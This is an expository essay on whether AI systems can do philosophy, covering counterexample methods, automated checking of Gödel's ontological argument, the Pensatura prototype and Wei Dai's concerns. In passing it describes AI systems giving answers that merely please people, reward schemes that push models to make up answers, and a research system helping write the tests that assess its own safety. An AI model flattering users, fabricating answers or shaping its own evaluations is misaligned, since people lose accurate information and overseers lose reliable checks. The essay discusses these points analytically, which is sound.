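# Whether AI systems could give reliable philosophical advice, and how competence in analysing concepts could be tested

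## Conceptual questions, definitions and counterexamples

Philosophical advice is help with questions such as what justice requires, whether people have free will, or when one person owes another the truth. People have long taken such questions to teachers, books and friends, and can now also take them to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems write fluent answers on almost any philosophical topic, but it is hard to tell whether the answers are good because nobody has a list of correct ones to check them against. Some researchers think the systems already do useful philosophical work. Others suspect that they are worse at philosophical judgment than at mathematics and programming, or hold that nobody should accept a philosophical answer on trust, whoever gives it. Weighing these views requires knowing how philosophers work on a question,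 and much of that work is proposing definitions and looking for counterexamples.

### Questions without an answer key

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as "conceptual" if it has no correct answer that anyone could realistically look up and no widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this definition, including ethics and the nature of free will and consciousness.

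A question can be unsolved without being conceptual. Nobody knows whether there is a fast general procedure for splitting large numbers into their prime factors, but mathematicians agree that finding one, or proving that none exists, would settle the question. Scientists may also not know whether a certain chemical causes cancer, but they have accepted ways of finding out. Many subjects include both conceptual questions and questions with an agreed way to settle them. In voting theory, it is a conceptual question what properties a good voting rule should have, but a proof can settle whether a given list of such properties is contradictory.

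The second property matters most, because without it there would be nothing for an adviser to be good at. Cooper and colleagues hold that people can evaluate arguments on philosophical topics more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can evaluate conclusions. Their example is utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It is hard to say whether the theory is true, but much easier to say that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is reasonable against a defender who has never mentioned the problem and nearly irrelevant against one who has limited the theory to finite cases.

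Cooper and colleagues admit that they cannot easily justify this claim in theory. They instead point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but opponents often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. That is decent evidence for a modest version of the claim. But two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about how much it weakens the view it targets, which is partly why the same researchers went on to collect expert ratings of individual objections.

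### Definitions and the cases that break them

A conceptual analysis states the conditions under which a concept applies. In the classic form, each condition is necessary (the concept applies to nothing that fails to meet it) and the conditions are together sufficient (the concept applies to anything that meets them all). A successful analysis picks out exactly the concept's extension, the set of things the concept applies to. A counterexample is a case that the proposed definition classifies wrongly.

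A definition can be too narrow, too broad, or both. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models attacked and repaired definitions, including "A game is an activity done for fun." This definition is too narrow because a professional poker player who gets no enjoyment out of a stressful evening at the table is still playing a game. It is also too broad because people sunbathe for fun, and sunbathing is not a game.

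Some proposed counterexamples fail. A model challenged a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity by describing a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The human raters rejected the counterexample because closeness is relative, and two miles can be close in open country. The definition already covered the family, so it did not need to be changed to accommodate this case.

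Philosophers also accept invented cases as counterexamples, because they want a definition to fit possible cases as well as actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since somebody else could have held the office first. An analysis of justice or knowledge is meant to be intensionally adequate, so a coherent story about a person who never lived can refute it.

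### Justice and the borrowed weapon

A famous early use of the method comes in the first book of Plato's *Republic*, from around 375 BC. Cephalus says the best thing about wealth is that it lets a man die without debts to gods or men. Socrates draws from this a definition of justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then describes a friend who lends you weapons while sane, goes mad, and demands them back. Returning them would satisfy the definition but would not be just, so the definition is too broad, and Cephalus gives it up at once.

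His son Polemarchus takes over and tries to repair the definition. He proposes that justice is giving each person what he is due. Socrates replies that the weapons are still, in a sense, due to their mad owner. Polemarchus then explains that what people owe is good to their friends and harm to their enemies. This handles the case of the weapons, since returning them would do the friend no good. Socrates objects that people misjudge one another, so a man who mistakes good people for enemies would be acting justly when he harms the innocent. Polemarchus then redefines a friend as someone who both seems good and is good.

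Unlike the earlier objections, which each rested on a case, Socrates's last objection rests on a principle. He argues that harming a horse makes it a worse horse, and that harming a man likewise makes him worse in the excellence proper to men. That excellence is justice, so whoever harms a man makes him less just, and a just man cannot do this by being just. Polemarchus agrees. A modern reader might not, since a thief can harm a man by taking his savings without making him less just. Paul Shorey, the translator, notes that the argument exploits an ambiguity in the Greek word for virtue, and he regards an earlier step, in which skill at guarding money turns out to be skill at stealing it, as a deliberate fallacy. The case of the borrowed weapon is much easier for the reader to assess, because it requires judging only one situation.

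By this point Socrates and his companions have refuted several definitions and have none left. Thrasymachus complains that Socrates has noticed that "it is easier to ask questions than to answer them". He is being rude, but he has identified two different skills, since someone can be very good at refuting definitions and have no idea how to construct one.

### Knowledge and the ten coins

The best-known modern counterexamples come from a paper of three pages, Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Its target is this definition, in which S is a person and P a statement:

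S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if a person is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, the second belief is justified too. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these things. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he does not know it, because it is true by luck. The three conditions are therefore not sufficient for knowledge, so the definition is too broad.

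Critics have also argued that the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a case from Colin Radford. Albert takes a history quiz, thinks he is guessing, and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, along with many other questions to which he thought he had no answer. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. This case has persuaded fewer people than Gettier's. Some reply that Albert does have the belief, tacitly, and others that he does not know the date.

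Smith inferred a truth from a falsehood, so one natural repair could be to add a fourth condition, that S has not inferred the belief from anything false. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry explains why this does not work in general. James, on a park bench, sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that perfectly imitates a dog, but a real dog is lying a few feet away, out of his sight. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck. It also seems to come directly from what he sees, without any inference, so it meets the fourth condition.

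Philosophers have since proposed many further conditions, but none of the resulting analyses has won wide acceptance. Some now doubt that knowledge has an analysis at all, and Deutsch, in *Conceptual analysis without concepts*, lists more than a dozen sceptics about conceptual analysis as a method. Yet nearly all philosophers who study knowledge accept that the three-part definition has counterexamples. Progress on a conceptual question often consists of agreeing that one answer is wrong without agreeing on which is right.

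### Games, and describing a concept versus changing it

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that every useful word can be defined by a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Early in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines someone who defines a game as moving objects about on a surface according to rules. The speaker is evidently thinking of board games, and can make the definition correct only by restricting it to them. Later Wittgenstein lists board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games, and tells the reader to "look and see whether there is anything common to all". He thinks they share no common feature, only "similarities overlapping and criss-crossing", which he compares to the resemblances between members of a family. If he is right, people can use the word "game" perfectly well although it has no such definition.

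The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits took up the challenge of defining "game" in *The Grasshopper* (1978). On his account, to play a game is to pursue a goal under rules that forbid the more efficient ways of reaching it, and to accept those rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts that she can't carry it there, which would be quicker, because without such rules there would be no golf. The definition covers chess and sprinting, and also poker played by someone who is miserable, since it doesn't require games to be fun. Children's make-believe is a harder case. When Drucker and Mahowald's raters considered make-believe with no fixed rules, four of the five people said it was not a game, while Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, firmly classified it as one. Suits can agree with the four, since his definition requires rules. A follower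 of Wittgenstein will say that Suits has defined a more precise concept than the one people ordinarily use.

That reply depends on whether Suits was describing a concept or proposing one. Conceptual analysis describes how a concept is used, so a poor fit with usage counts against it, while conceptual engineering proposes how a concept should be used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptions of Analysis in Analytic Philosophy* traces conceptual engineering back at least to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, as the scientific concept of temperature replaces warmth. Sally Haslanger argued in 2000 that the ordinary concepts of gender and race have bad effects on society and need replacing, though she later described her project more as clarifying concepts that people already have.

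A definition offered as a proposal may depart from usage, as an example from mathematics shows. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition has the property mathematicians need, which is that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which nobody meant by "ordered pair". That would be a defect in a description of the ordinary notion, but it does no harm in a proposal, because the definition still has the property mathematicians need.

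In practice, describing what a word means and proposing what it ought to mean overlap. Frank Jackson, a prominent defender of conceptual analysis, allows that an analyst may have to do some "massaging of folk intuitions". An adviser should still make clear which of the two it is offering, because a proposal for what "consent" ought to mean doesn't answer someone who asks what it does mean.

### Training and grading language models

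A language model is a very large set of numbers, which developers first adjust so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. As Cooper and colleagues point out, that collection presumably contains both good and bad philosophical reasoning, so the model learns to continue either. Developers then train it on human preferences. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they favour, which can include answers that merely please them. A further method uses verifiable feedback, which comes from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests. Models have improved quickly on these tasks, but conceptual questions, by definition, can't be checked this way. Researchers can instead use a model judge, a language model that grades the output of language models. A model judge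 is fast and cheap, but its grades are useful roughly to the extent that they agree with those of competent people. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the model judge accepted roughly twice as many counterexamples as the human raters did.

### Four kinds of help

If someone attracted to utilitarianism asks an AI system for advice, the system could explain which versions of the theory exist, who rejects them, and why. These are largely matters of fact, which a reader can check in an encyclopedia.

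An AI system could also produce objections, which takes some inventiveness. A bad objection may do little harm if the person asking can recognise it. A philosopher who receives ten objections and finds two good ones has gained something, but a beginner who cannot tell which two are good may give up a sound view for a poor reason.

People may also ask an AI system to judge arguments. For example, someone may already know the objection about infinite well-being and want to know whether it applies to their version of the theory. The answer is harder to check, because someone who asks for a judgment is usually unsure of their own. However, researchers can measure how often the system's verdicts agree with those of experts over many arguments.

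Recommending a conclusion means telling the person whether to accept the theory. It draws on everything above and also requires weighing considerations against each other, which philosophers have no agreed method for doing. Nobody can mark the recommendation itself right or wrong, so confidence in it has to come from the reasons offered or from the system's record on other tasks.

Reliability may differ between these tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. An answer that is easy to check is also not necessarily more likely to be right. For example, a system can misreport a well-documented position or reach a true conclusion that nobody can confirm.

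## The case that AI can do useful philosophy

Much philosophical work is laborious. A theory of knowledge has to survive other people's counterexamples, and it may rest on claims about language or probability that its author has no time to check. David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, thinks AI systems can take over much of this labour. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) predicts that they will drive a significant share of philosophical research, and that philosophy will become "capital-intensive", meaning that its results will depend on how much money people spend on computing.

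### Strohmaier's argument from scale

His argument has roughly this form:

1. Philosophical questions depend on one another across different areas of the subject.
2. AI systems can trace these dependences, formalise theories and test them on a scale that people cannot match.
3. This work needs only modest inventiveness, which AI systems have already shown.
4. Therefore, spending more on computing will produce more and better philosophy.

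In support of the first premise, Strohmaier points out that a question in metaphysics may depend on issues in semantics, epistemology or even physics. According to Laas's Estonian radio commentary *filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("on the automation of philosophy"), Louis Vervoort's recent book on AI and philosophical problems starts from a similar idea. Vervoort wants an account of causation that fits both everyday and scientific thinking and leaves people responsible for what they freely choose. He would first map the existing solutions, then build one coherent theory that solves as many connected problems as possible. He thinks language models already do the mapping very well and will do more and more of the theory-building.

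The first premise also creates a difficulty for the optimists. If a question about free will depends on a disputed question about causation, tracing the connection may usefully show that a position has more undefended assumptions than anyone had noticed, but it does not settle either question.

The second premise concerns work that philosophers could do in principle but rarely have time for. An AI system can look for relevant claims in distant debates, formalise published theories (write them in a logical language with exact rules about what follows from what) and use software to construct counterexamples. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* adds that such work mostly needs no physical experiments. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you choose whether to take one box or two after a very good predictor has filled them according to its prediction of your choice. Philosophers can study this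 without a laboratory, so faster thinking could speed up philosophy more than biology. Forethought does not claim that this is enough to make AI systems good at philosophy.

Strohmaier finds the prose of present AI systems painful and says they tend to dwell on minor technical points. But one system has found a new way of multiplying four-by-four matrices, and he thinks a system that can do that is inventive enough to try out many formalisations of a theory and test each against cases. His argument therefore does not rely on future breakthroughs.

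Licon (2025) goes further in *Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future*, suggesting that philosophers who prize deep truths should perhaps leave the search to artificial philosophers, since people have always handed tasks to whoever is better equipped for them. This follows only if artificial philosophers are better equipped, and Strohmaier himself says that there are so far no well-documented cases of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. His best evidence comes from mathematics. However, a different kind of AI had an earlier success in philosophy itself.

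### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove from concepts alone that God exists. The logician Kurt Gödel left one in a manuscript of 1970, having worked on it apparently since the 1940s, according to *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*. Its basic notion is that of a "positive" property, which Gödel constrains with axioms but does not define. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, used computers to check a version by the logician Dana Scott, which has five axioms (A) and three definitions (D):

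- A1: Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- A2: Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- D1: A being is Godlike if it has every positive property.
- A3: Being Godlike is positive.
- A4: A positive property is necessarily positive.
- D2: An essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its properties.
- D3: A thing necessarily exists if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it.
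- A5: Necessary existence is positive.

The first half of the proof shows that a Godlike being is possible. A property that nothing could have, such as being different from itself, necessarily implies every property, because nothing could have it and lack another. If such a property were positive, A2 would make its negation positive too, which A1 rules out. So any positive property is one that something could have. Being Godlike is positive, so there could be a Godlike being.

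The second half moves from possible to necessary existence. Any property of a Godlike being must be positive, because otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would have that instead. By A4 the property is also positive in every other possible situation, so any Godlike being there would have it too. Being Godlike is therefore an essence of a Godlike being. By A5 such a being also has necessary existence, so if a Godlike being exists, one exists necessarily.

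Since a Godlike being is possible, it is possible that one necessarily exists. The last step needs a rule from KB, a system of modal logic, which is the logic of possibility and necessity. In KB, if a second possible world (a complete way things could be) is possible from the first, the first is also possible from the second. Whatever is necessary at the second world is then true at the first, so a Godlike being exists, and exists necessarily.

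Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo gave these statements to theorem provers, programs that search for a proof of a statement from given axioms. The provers LEO-II and Satallax derived the theorems automatically. Nitpick, a program that searches for a situation in which a set of statements is true, found one for Scott's axioms, which showed that the axioms do not contradict each other. People had argued over whether the proof needed a stronger system than KB, called S5, and the researchers found that KB is enough.

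They then tried Gödel's own definition of an essence, which does not require the thing to have the property. Scott had added that requirement because it seemed natural to him, as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Benzmüller's later account of the work, explains. Without it, Nitpick no longer found a situation in which the axioms were all true, and LEO-II derived a contradiction from them:

1. Being different from itself necessarily implies every property, so it now counts as an essence of everything.
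2. For anything to exist necessarily, there would have to be something that is different from itself.
3. There cannot be such a thing, so nothing could have necessary existence.
4. But necessary existence is positive, and a positive property is one that something could have.

The formal version in *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1poss*, a file for the proof-checking program Isabelle, is also short, but the first proof was hard to read. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that LEO-II's output took a long time to understand and that they had to reconstruct it in Isabelle. They also say that the contradiction had gone unnoticed since the early 1970s. When the mathematician Timothy Chow called the contradiction "a minor, fixable bug" on a mailing list, Benzmüller (2022) replied in *Odifreddi* that he knew of no earlier report of it.

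Both descriptions are fair. Scott's added clause repairs the argument without changing its main idea, but readers had missed the problem in this famous proof for about forty years. It is a good example of the patient checking that Strohmaier expects AI to do. Communications of the ACM reported that Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had a similar success when they checked Anselm's eleventh-century argument with a program called Prover9. The program confirmed that the conclusion follows and greatly reduced the number of premises needed.

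### What the provers left open

The computers showed that Scott's conclusion follows from his axioms, but not that the axioms are true or that they capture what anyone means by a perfect being. If the only possible world contained just a pebble, and "positive" meant "true of the pebble", all five axioms would hold and the pebble would be Godlike. A believer will reply that this is not what "positive" means, and a theorem prover cannot help with that disagreement. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo say that discussing the concepts and axioms remains a human responsibility.

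Formalising an argument can still show what else someone must accept if they accept its premises. Scott's axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result known as the modal collapse. If it holds, you could not have eaten anything for breakfast other than what you ate. Many people would take this as a reason to reject one of the axioms, but some scholars think Gödel did not regard the collapse as a defect.

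A recent dispute about the collapse is also the closest thing to the missing case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem, although it came out two months before Strohmaier's post. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes claimed that the collapse is built into any argument in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. An ultrafilter is roughly a coherent collection of properties that contains, for every property, either that property or its negation, but not both. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, refutes their claim with a counterexample.

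The model has two possible worlds and one individual. At each world, the positive properties are the ones the individual has there, so they form an ultrafilter and the individual is Godlike at both worlds. If a statement q is true at the second world and false at the first, then q is true but not necessary at the second, so the collapse fails.

The example also shows that A4 causes the collapse. The individual has the property of being such that q is true, but only at the second world. The property is positive there, so by A4 it would have to be positive at the first world too, and q would then have to be true at that world. Benzmüller proves that for any such ultrafilter, A4 holds exactly when the collapse does.

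He states that Claude helped him prepare the paper, particularly the formal proofs for the computer, and that he verified all of it himself. This is evidence that a language model can help with serious philosophical work, but not that it solved the problem, because Nitpick, a conventional program, first found the counterexample. In Benzmüller's earlier account, such work required an expert on the subject, a logician who could operate the provers, and the provers themselves. Language models may be most useful in the logician's role, because translating arguments into formal language is slow and few philosophers can do it.

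Even so, the proof does not end the dispute. Benzmüller allows that Odifreddi and Gomes may have meant an ultrafilter that is the same at every world. If so, their claim is correct for Gödel's positive properties, and the remaining question is whether that sameness should count as part of the "ultrafilter structure". Checking the proofs by computer does not settle that question, because it is about how to use a concept.

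### Pensatura

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros used to defend a more modest role for AI in philosophy. In 2021 they argued on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, that AI would probably be less useful to the subject unless philosophers helped to develop it. In their 2023 *Metaphilosophy* article, *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, they compared AI's possible effect on philosophy to that of the invention of writing. In both pieces they discussed tools that support human philosophers and set aside systems that could do much of the core work themselves.

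They have since moved into industry and built a prototype of such a system, called Pensatura. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) thinks their earlier view was not optimistic enough. The aim is "philosophy on demand", fast enough to inform important decisions. In his example, a research system has helped to write the tests by which an AI laboratory assesses it, and the laboratory must decide how much authority the system should have.

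According to its builders, Pensatura coordinates many AI tasks, which search for sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an overall answer. For each argument, it records the premises, the conclusion and a separate claim about how the premises support the conclusion. Suppose one premise is that the research system passed every test, and the conclusion is that the laboratory can safely give it more authority. The support claim might be that passing these tests is good evidence of safety. If someone objects that the system helped to write the tests, this weakens the support claim without disputing the premise. The support claim can therefore have its own grounds and objections. When Pensatura interprets an author, it keeps rival readings and separates what the author argued from later improvements. Later inquiries can reuse or challenge any part of the record.

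The prototype also uses Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Lean can catch a faulty inference, but as with Gödel's axioms, it cannot show that the premises are true or that the formal version has the same meaning as the original argument.

Clay and Ontiveros also report "machinery for probabilistic assessment". Probabilities can correct the common mistake of overestimating how likely it is that all of an argument's premises are true. Five independent premises that are each 90 percent likely have only a 59 percent chance of all being true. But nobody can check the probability that a machine deserves moral consideration against what happened, as weather forecasters can with their probabilities.

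All of these claims come from the prototype's builders, and nobody outside the project appears to have published a test of it. For now, Pensatura covers only philosophical questions about AI research. Clay says that Pensatura already processes about two billion tokens (fragments of words) a day and expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027, but those figures don't measure the quality of the work. Clay asks philosophers to help work out when the output of such a system would count as a success, so the project does not yet have a settled standard. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, finds the project interesting but doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

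### Scale without a check

Strohmaier agrees that his argument works best where software can verify results. He names decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, which includes Gödel's argument. In these areas a system can try thousands of proofs and discard the bad ones with almost no human effort.

Even there, more computing is not always enough. Under one of Gödel's axioms, combining positive properties gives another positive property. If that axiom covers only two properties at a time, the axioms no longer imply that a Godlike being is possible, but every counterexample showing this is infinite. Nitpick searches only finite structures, so it could have run forever without finding one. Benzmüller had to construct one explicitly.

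Without an automatic check, it is hard to tell good output from bad. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 counterexamples, of which 100 are good, and a model judge accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. It passes on 90 good counterexamples and 180 bad ones. With ten times the computing, it would pass on 900 good ones and 1,800 bad ones, so a philosopher reading the list would still find that two out of three fail. Running the judge several times can remove random mistakes, but not mistakes it makes every time.

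Strohmaier replies that where philosophy reaches no definite conclusions, AI systems can still help to establish "which positions can reach a rational equilibrium". He presumably means positions that a reasonable person could still hold after working through the objections and adjusting their other beliefs. The systems could explore thousands of possible moves in a debate and compare ways of combining philosophers' published judgments. Noichl is more sceptical in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, but gives this idea some support. He doubts that systems like those available when he wrote can produce interesting philosophy independently, but thinks they can already help to organise the existing literature.

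This is a good reply to the charge that AI is useless without an answer key. A map of the debate over Gödel's argument could show a defender of Scott's version that they must either accept the modal collapse or change something, and what they would have to give up with each change. Human philosophers do much of their work this way, also without an answer key.

But several incompatible positions may each be in equilibrium, and then the map is not enough to choose between them. Drawing the map also takes judgment about whether an objection succeeds and whether a formal version is faithful to the text. Combining published opinions still requires judgment, since the result depends on whose opinions count and for how much. So outside the formal areas, the value of more computing depends heavily on how good the systems' philosophical judgment is.

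## The case that AI's philosophical judgment may lag behind its other abilities

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks AI systems may become excellent at science and programming while their philosophical judgment stays poor. When Fin Moorhouse of Forethought interviewed him in 2026, they discussed whether a dangerous lag of this kind is inevitable. Dai has given his reasons piecemeal over several years, in blog posts and in replies to other people. Together they make up this argument:

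1. Some very important decisions depend on the answers to philosophical questions.
2. Nobody understands well how philosophy makes progress, so nobody can simply program a computer to do it.
3. Training works best where people or computers can quickly check the answers, which they can't do in philosophy.
4. People often fail to recognise good philosophy, so they can't reliably train AI systems to produce it by rewarding it.
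5. AI systems may therefore be worse at philosophy than at other things when people come to rely on them, and their philosophical mistakes could do great harm.

The conclusion is about an AI system's relative abilities. A system that was better at philosophy than most people could still worry Dai if it were much better still at inventing technologies that raise new philosophical questions.

### Decisions that depend on philosophy

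In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai writes that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of the future's potential. One unfamiliar ethical question he raises is whether insects and learning algorithms deserve moral concern. If people run billions of such algorithms, a wrong answer could lead to suffering on a huge scale, or to huge sacrifices for things that feel nothing.

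Some critics accept that these questions matter but deny that they are urgent. In a comment on Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, someone who was building a company argued that people first have to survive the next few years, and that ordinary decent values are good enough to avoid most of the worst futures. Dai replied that everyone dying isn't the worst possible outcome. He also thought it might be wrong to build an AI that serves its makers without first making sure the resulting civilisation would be safe. The exchange shows that setting priorities already involves some philosophy, but not that anyone must finish the philosophy before acting. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon can reasonably try to delay it first, as the commenter proposed.

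Another critic doubts that people would hand important decisions to systems they knew to be bad at philosophy, since nobody would employ AI mathematicians who were bad at mathematics. Dai worries that people wouldn't know the systems were bad at it. He says almost nobody trusts AI systems with philosophy today, but many people might if the systems seemed to improve without actually improving. He also expects faster technological progress to create urgent philosophical problems, which would tempt people to let AI systems answer them. The comparison with mathematicians supports the critic only if people can spot bad philosophy about as easily as bad mathematics.

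### How philosophy makes progress

Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. A proof can end a debate in mathematics, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but he suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough to end one in philosophy.

He compares it to a machine that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's version can edit what it has printed. It solves a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and ends up with the right answer, even if it never stops running. Someone watching the machine therefore can't tell whether the current answer is the final one. Similarly, a philosopher convinced by the latest argument about free will can't tell whether a later argument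 will change their mind.

An obvious way to build an artificial philosopher is to have a system imitate human ones. To explain why this might fail, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing ideas and arguments;
- evaluating them;
- changing how one proposes and evaluates, in the light of past arguments.

A philosopher who reads Gettier's paper gives up a definition of knowledge and learns to look for lucky true beliefs when testing the next one. Developers could perhaps train a system to evaluate arguments roughly as people do, and then have a computer search for the arguments it rates highest. But this would leave out how people come up with new arguments, and how those arguments change the way people evaluate later ones. Dai thinks both are "very hard or impossible" for machine learning to capture, because there are few examples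 of people coming up with new arguments, and because the changes happen inside people's heads.

He was too pessimistic about proposing objections and counterexamples. Language models now produce both on request, and some are good. His point about changes in how philosophers judge arguments is harder to assess. Philosophers record some of these changes when they explain in print why they no longer trust a certain kind of argument, and models learn from those records. But even if a system had learned all three activities, nobody would have a good way to confirm that it would reach the same answers as people in the long run.

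A commenter on the post proposed a test in which researchers build increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with careful human reasoning. If the models' answers kept agreeing as the models improved, people could gradually come to trust them. The answers wouldn't have to be identical, so long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable.

Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet, and so nobody would test for. He would prefer to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science. This is a demanding standard, since scientists made a great deal of progress before anyone could say clearly how science works, and Dai thinks people still can't say it fully. But he is right that agreement between the models would be weak evidence if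 they had all been trained on much the same texts, because they could then share blind spots.

There may also be no correct way to do philosophy. The commenter who ran a company raised this possibility, and Dai called it a real one that more people should study. The commenter also thought that philosophers get confused when they reason for long without testing their ideas against reality. He said that running a company had clarified more for him than reading and thinking could have. Dai asked which philosophical questions it would clarify. Running a company might well teach someone about their own values or why people act as they do, but it is much less clear how it would help with Newcomb's problem.

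### Training on answers that can be checked

Image generators used to be notorious for drawing people with too many fingers. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai says hands are a much easier problem than philosophy, because anyone can recognise a badly drawn hand. Developers therefore get quick feedback, and they can take more photographs if they need more examples. Good examples of philosophy are scarce, and much of what is called philosophy is unhelpful.

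Verifiable feedback has driven the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The blog post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* extends Dai's concern, raising the question of whether this training could make models worse at philosophy. A typical grading scheme gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so the training favours guessing. According to the post, OpenAI's model o3 made up answers to 33 percent of factual questions about people, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor o1. A habit of answering everything could be a serious weakness in philosophy, where the right response is sometimes that the question is confused.

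The training may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces. On some mathematics and programming problems, models with this training solve more than the versions without it when given one attempt at each problem, but fewer when given many. Other researchers dispute that this holds generally. The training also helps models follow long arguments and check each step, which philosophers need to do too. Apparently nobody has compared versions of a model from before and after this training on philosophical work, so the evidence supports Dai's claim that philosophy benefits less from it, but not the stronger claim that philosophy suffers.

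Dai's critics reply that philosophy and science need similar abilities. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that humans evolved a general ability to reason and later used it to learn some philosophical truths, even though solving Newcomb's problem never helped anyone survive or reproduce. AI systems might acquire philosophical competence in the same way, as a by-product of becoming very intelligent. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* also concludes that AI systems at or above human level would be philosophical.

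This is plausible for finding ambiguities and hidden assumptions, which matter in science too. It is less convincing for judging how much an argument weakens a view, and extra reasoning has so far barely improved how well language models judge philosophical arguments. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, which wouldn't help if it started from the wrong ones.

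He thinks the most promising way to use the connection with science comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would then put philosophical questions to the systems that did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts. This could filter out systems with bad habits like overconfidence. But suppose one system holds that enough tiny pains can outweigh the torture of one person, and another holds that they never can. If the two predict elections and chemical reactions equally well, their records give no reason to prefer either answer.

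### The contrast with mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not yet made public. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) reports that they contain 337 results on open problems. OpenAI said the average result took about three hours of computing. No AI system has a comparable record in philosophy. An important reason is that mathematicians agree on what a proof is, so the proof-checking program Lean can check any proof that someone has formalised.

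Mathematicians have not checked and understood everything in OpenAI's release of AI-written maths papers. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors. The company's mathematics advisory group called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of human understanding of the work. It also asked for the prompts and the models' recorded reasoning, so that others could see how the results were produced. Dana Moshkovitz, who studies the theory of computation, found the writing so bad that people can't read it without help from AI, but she expects mathematicians to learn a lot from it.

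Mathematicians also have to judge things that the proof checker Lean can't settle, such as whether a result is interesting. But they can often know that a result is true before they understand why it matters, whereas philosophers usually have to understand an argument before they can tell whether it is good.

Weinberg argues that some philosophical problems can be solved, at least in principle, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment. He therefore rejects the idea that philosophy is safe from AI because its problems have no solutions. He adds that most philosophical "solutions" are the second halves of if-then statements, and he expects AI systems to be good at working out what follows from what. If he is right, the lag that Dai predicts would be uneven. AI systems could soon be better than people at showing what utilitarianism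 implies about future generations without being any better at deciding whether to accept it.

### Recognising good philosophy

Philosophers who have read the same books often reach opposite conclusions. Dai pictures a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially. If every argument receives three replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 replies. Nobody knows how much of the tree philosophers must explore to settle a question, so they rely on judgment to choose which branches to follow. AI systems can add branches quickly, but they may choose the wrong ones to follow or produce more than anyone can read.

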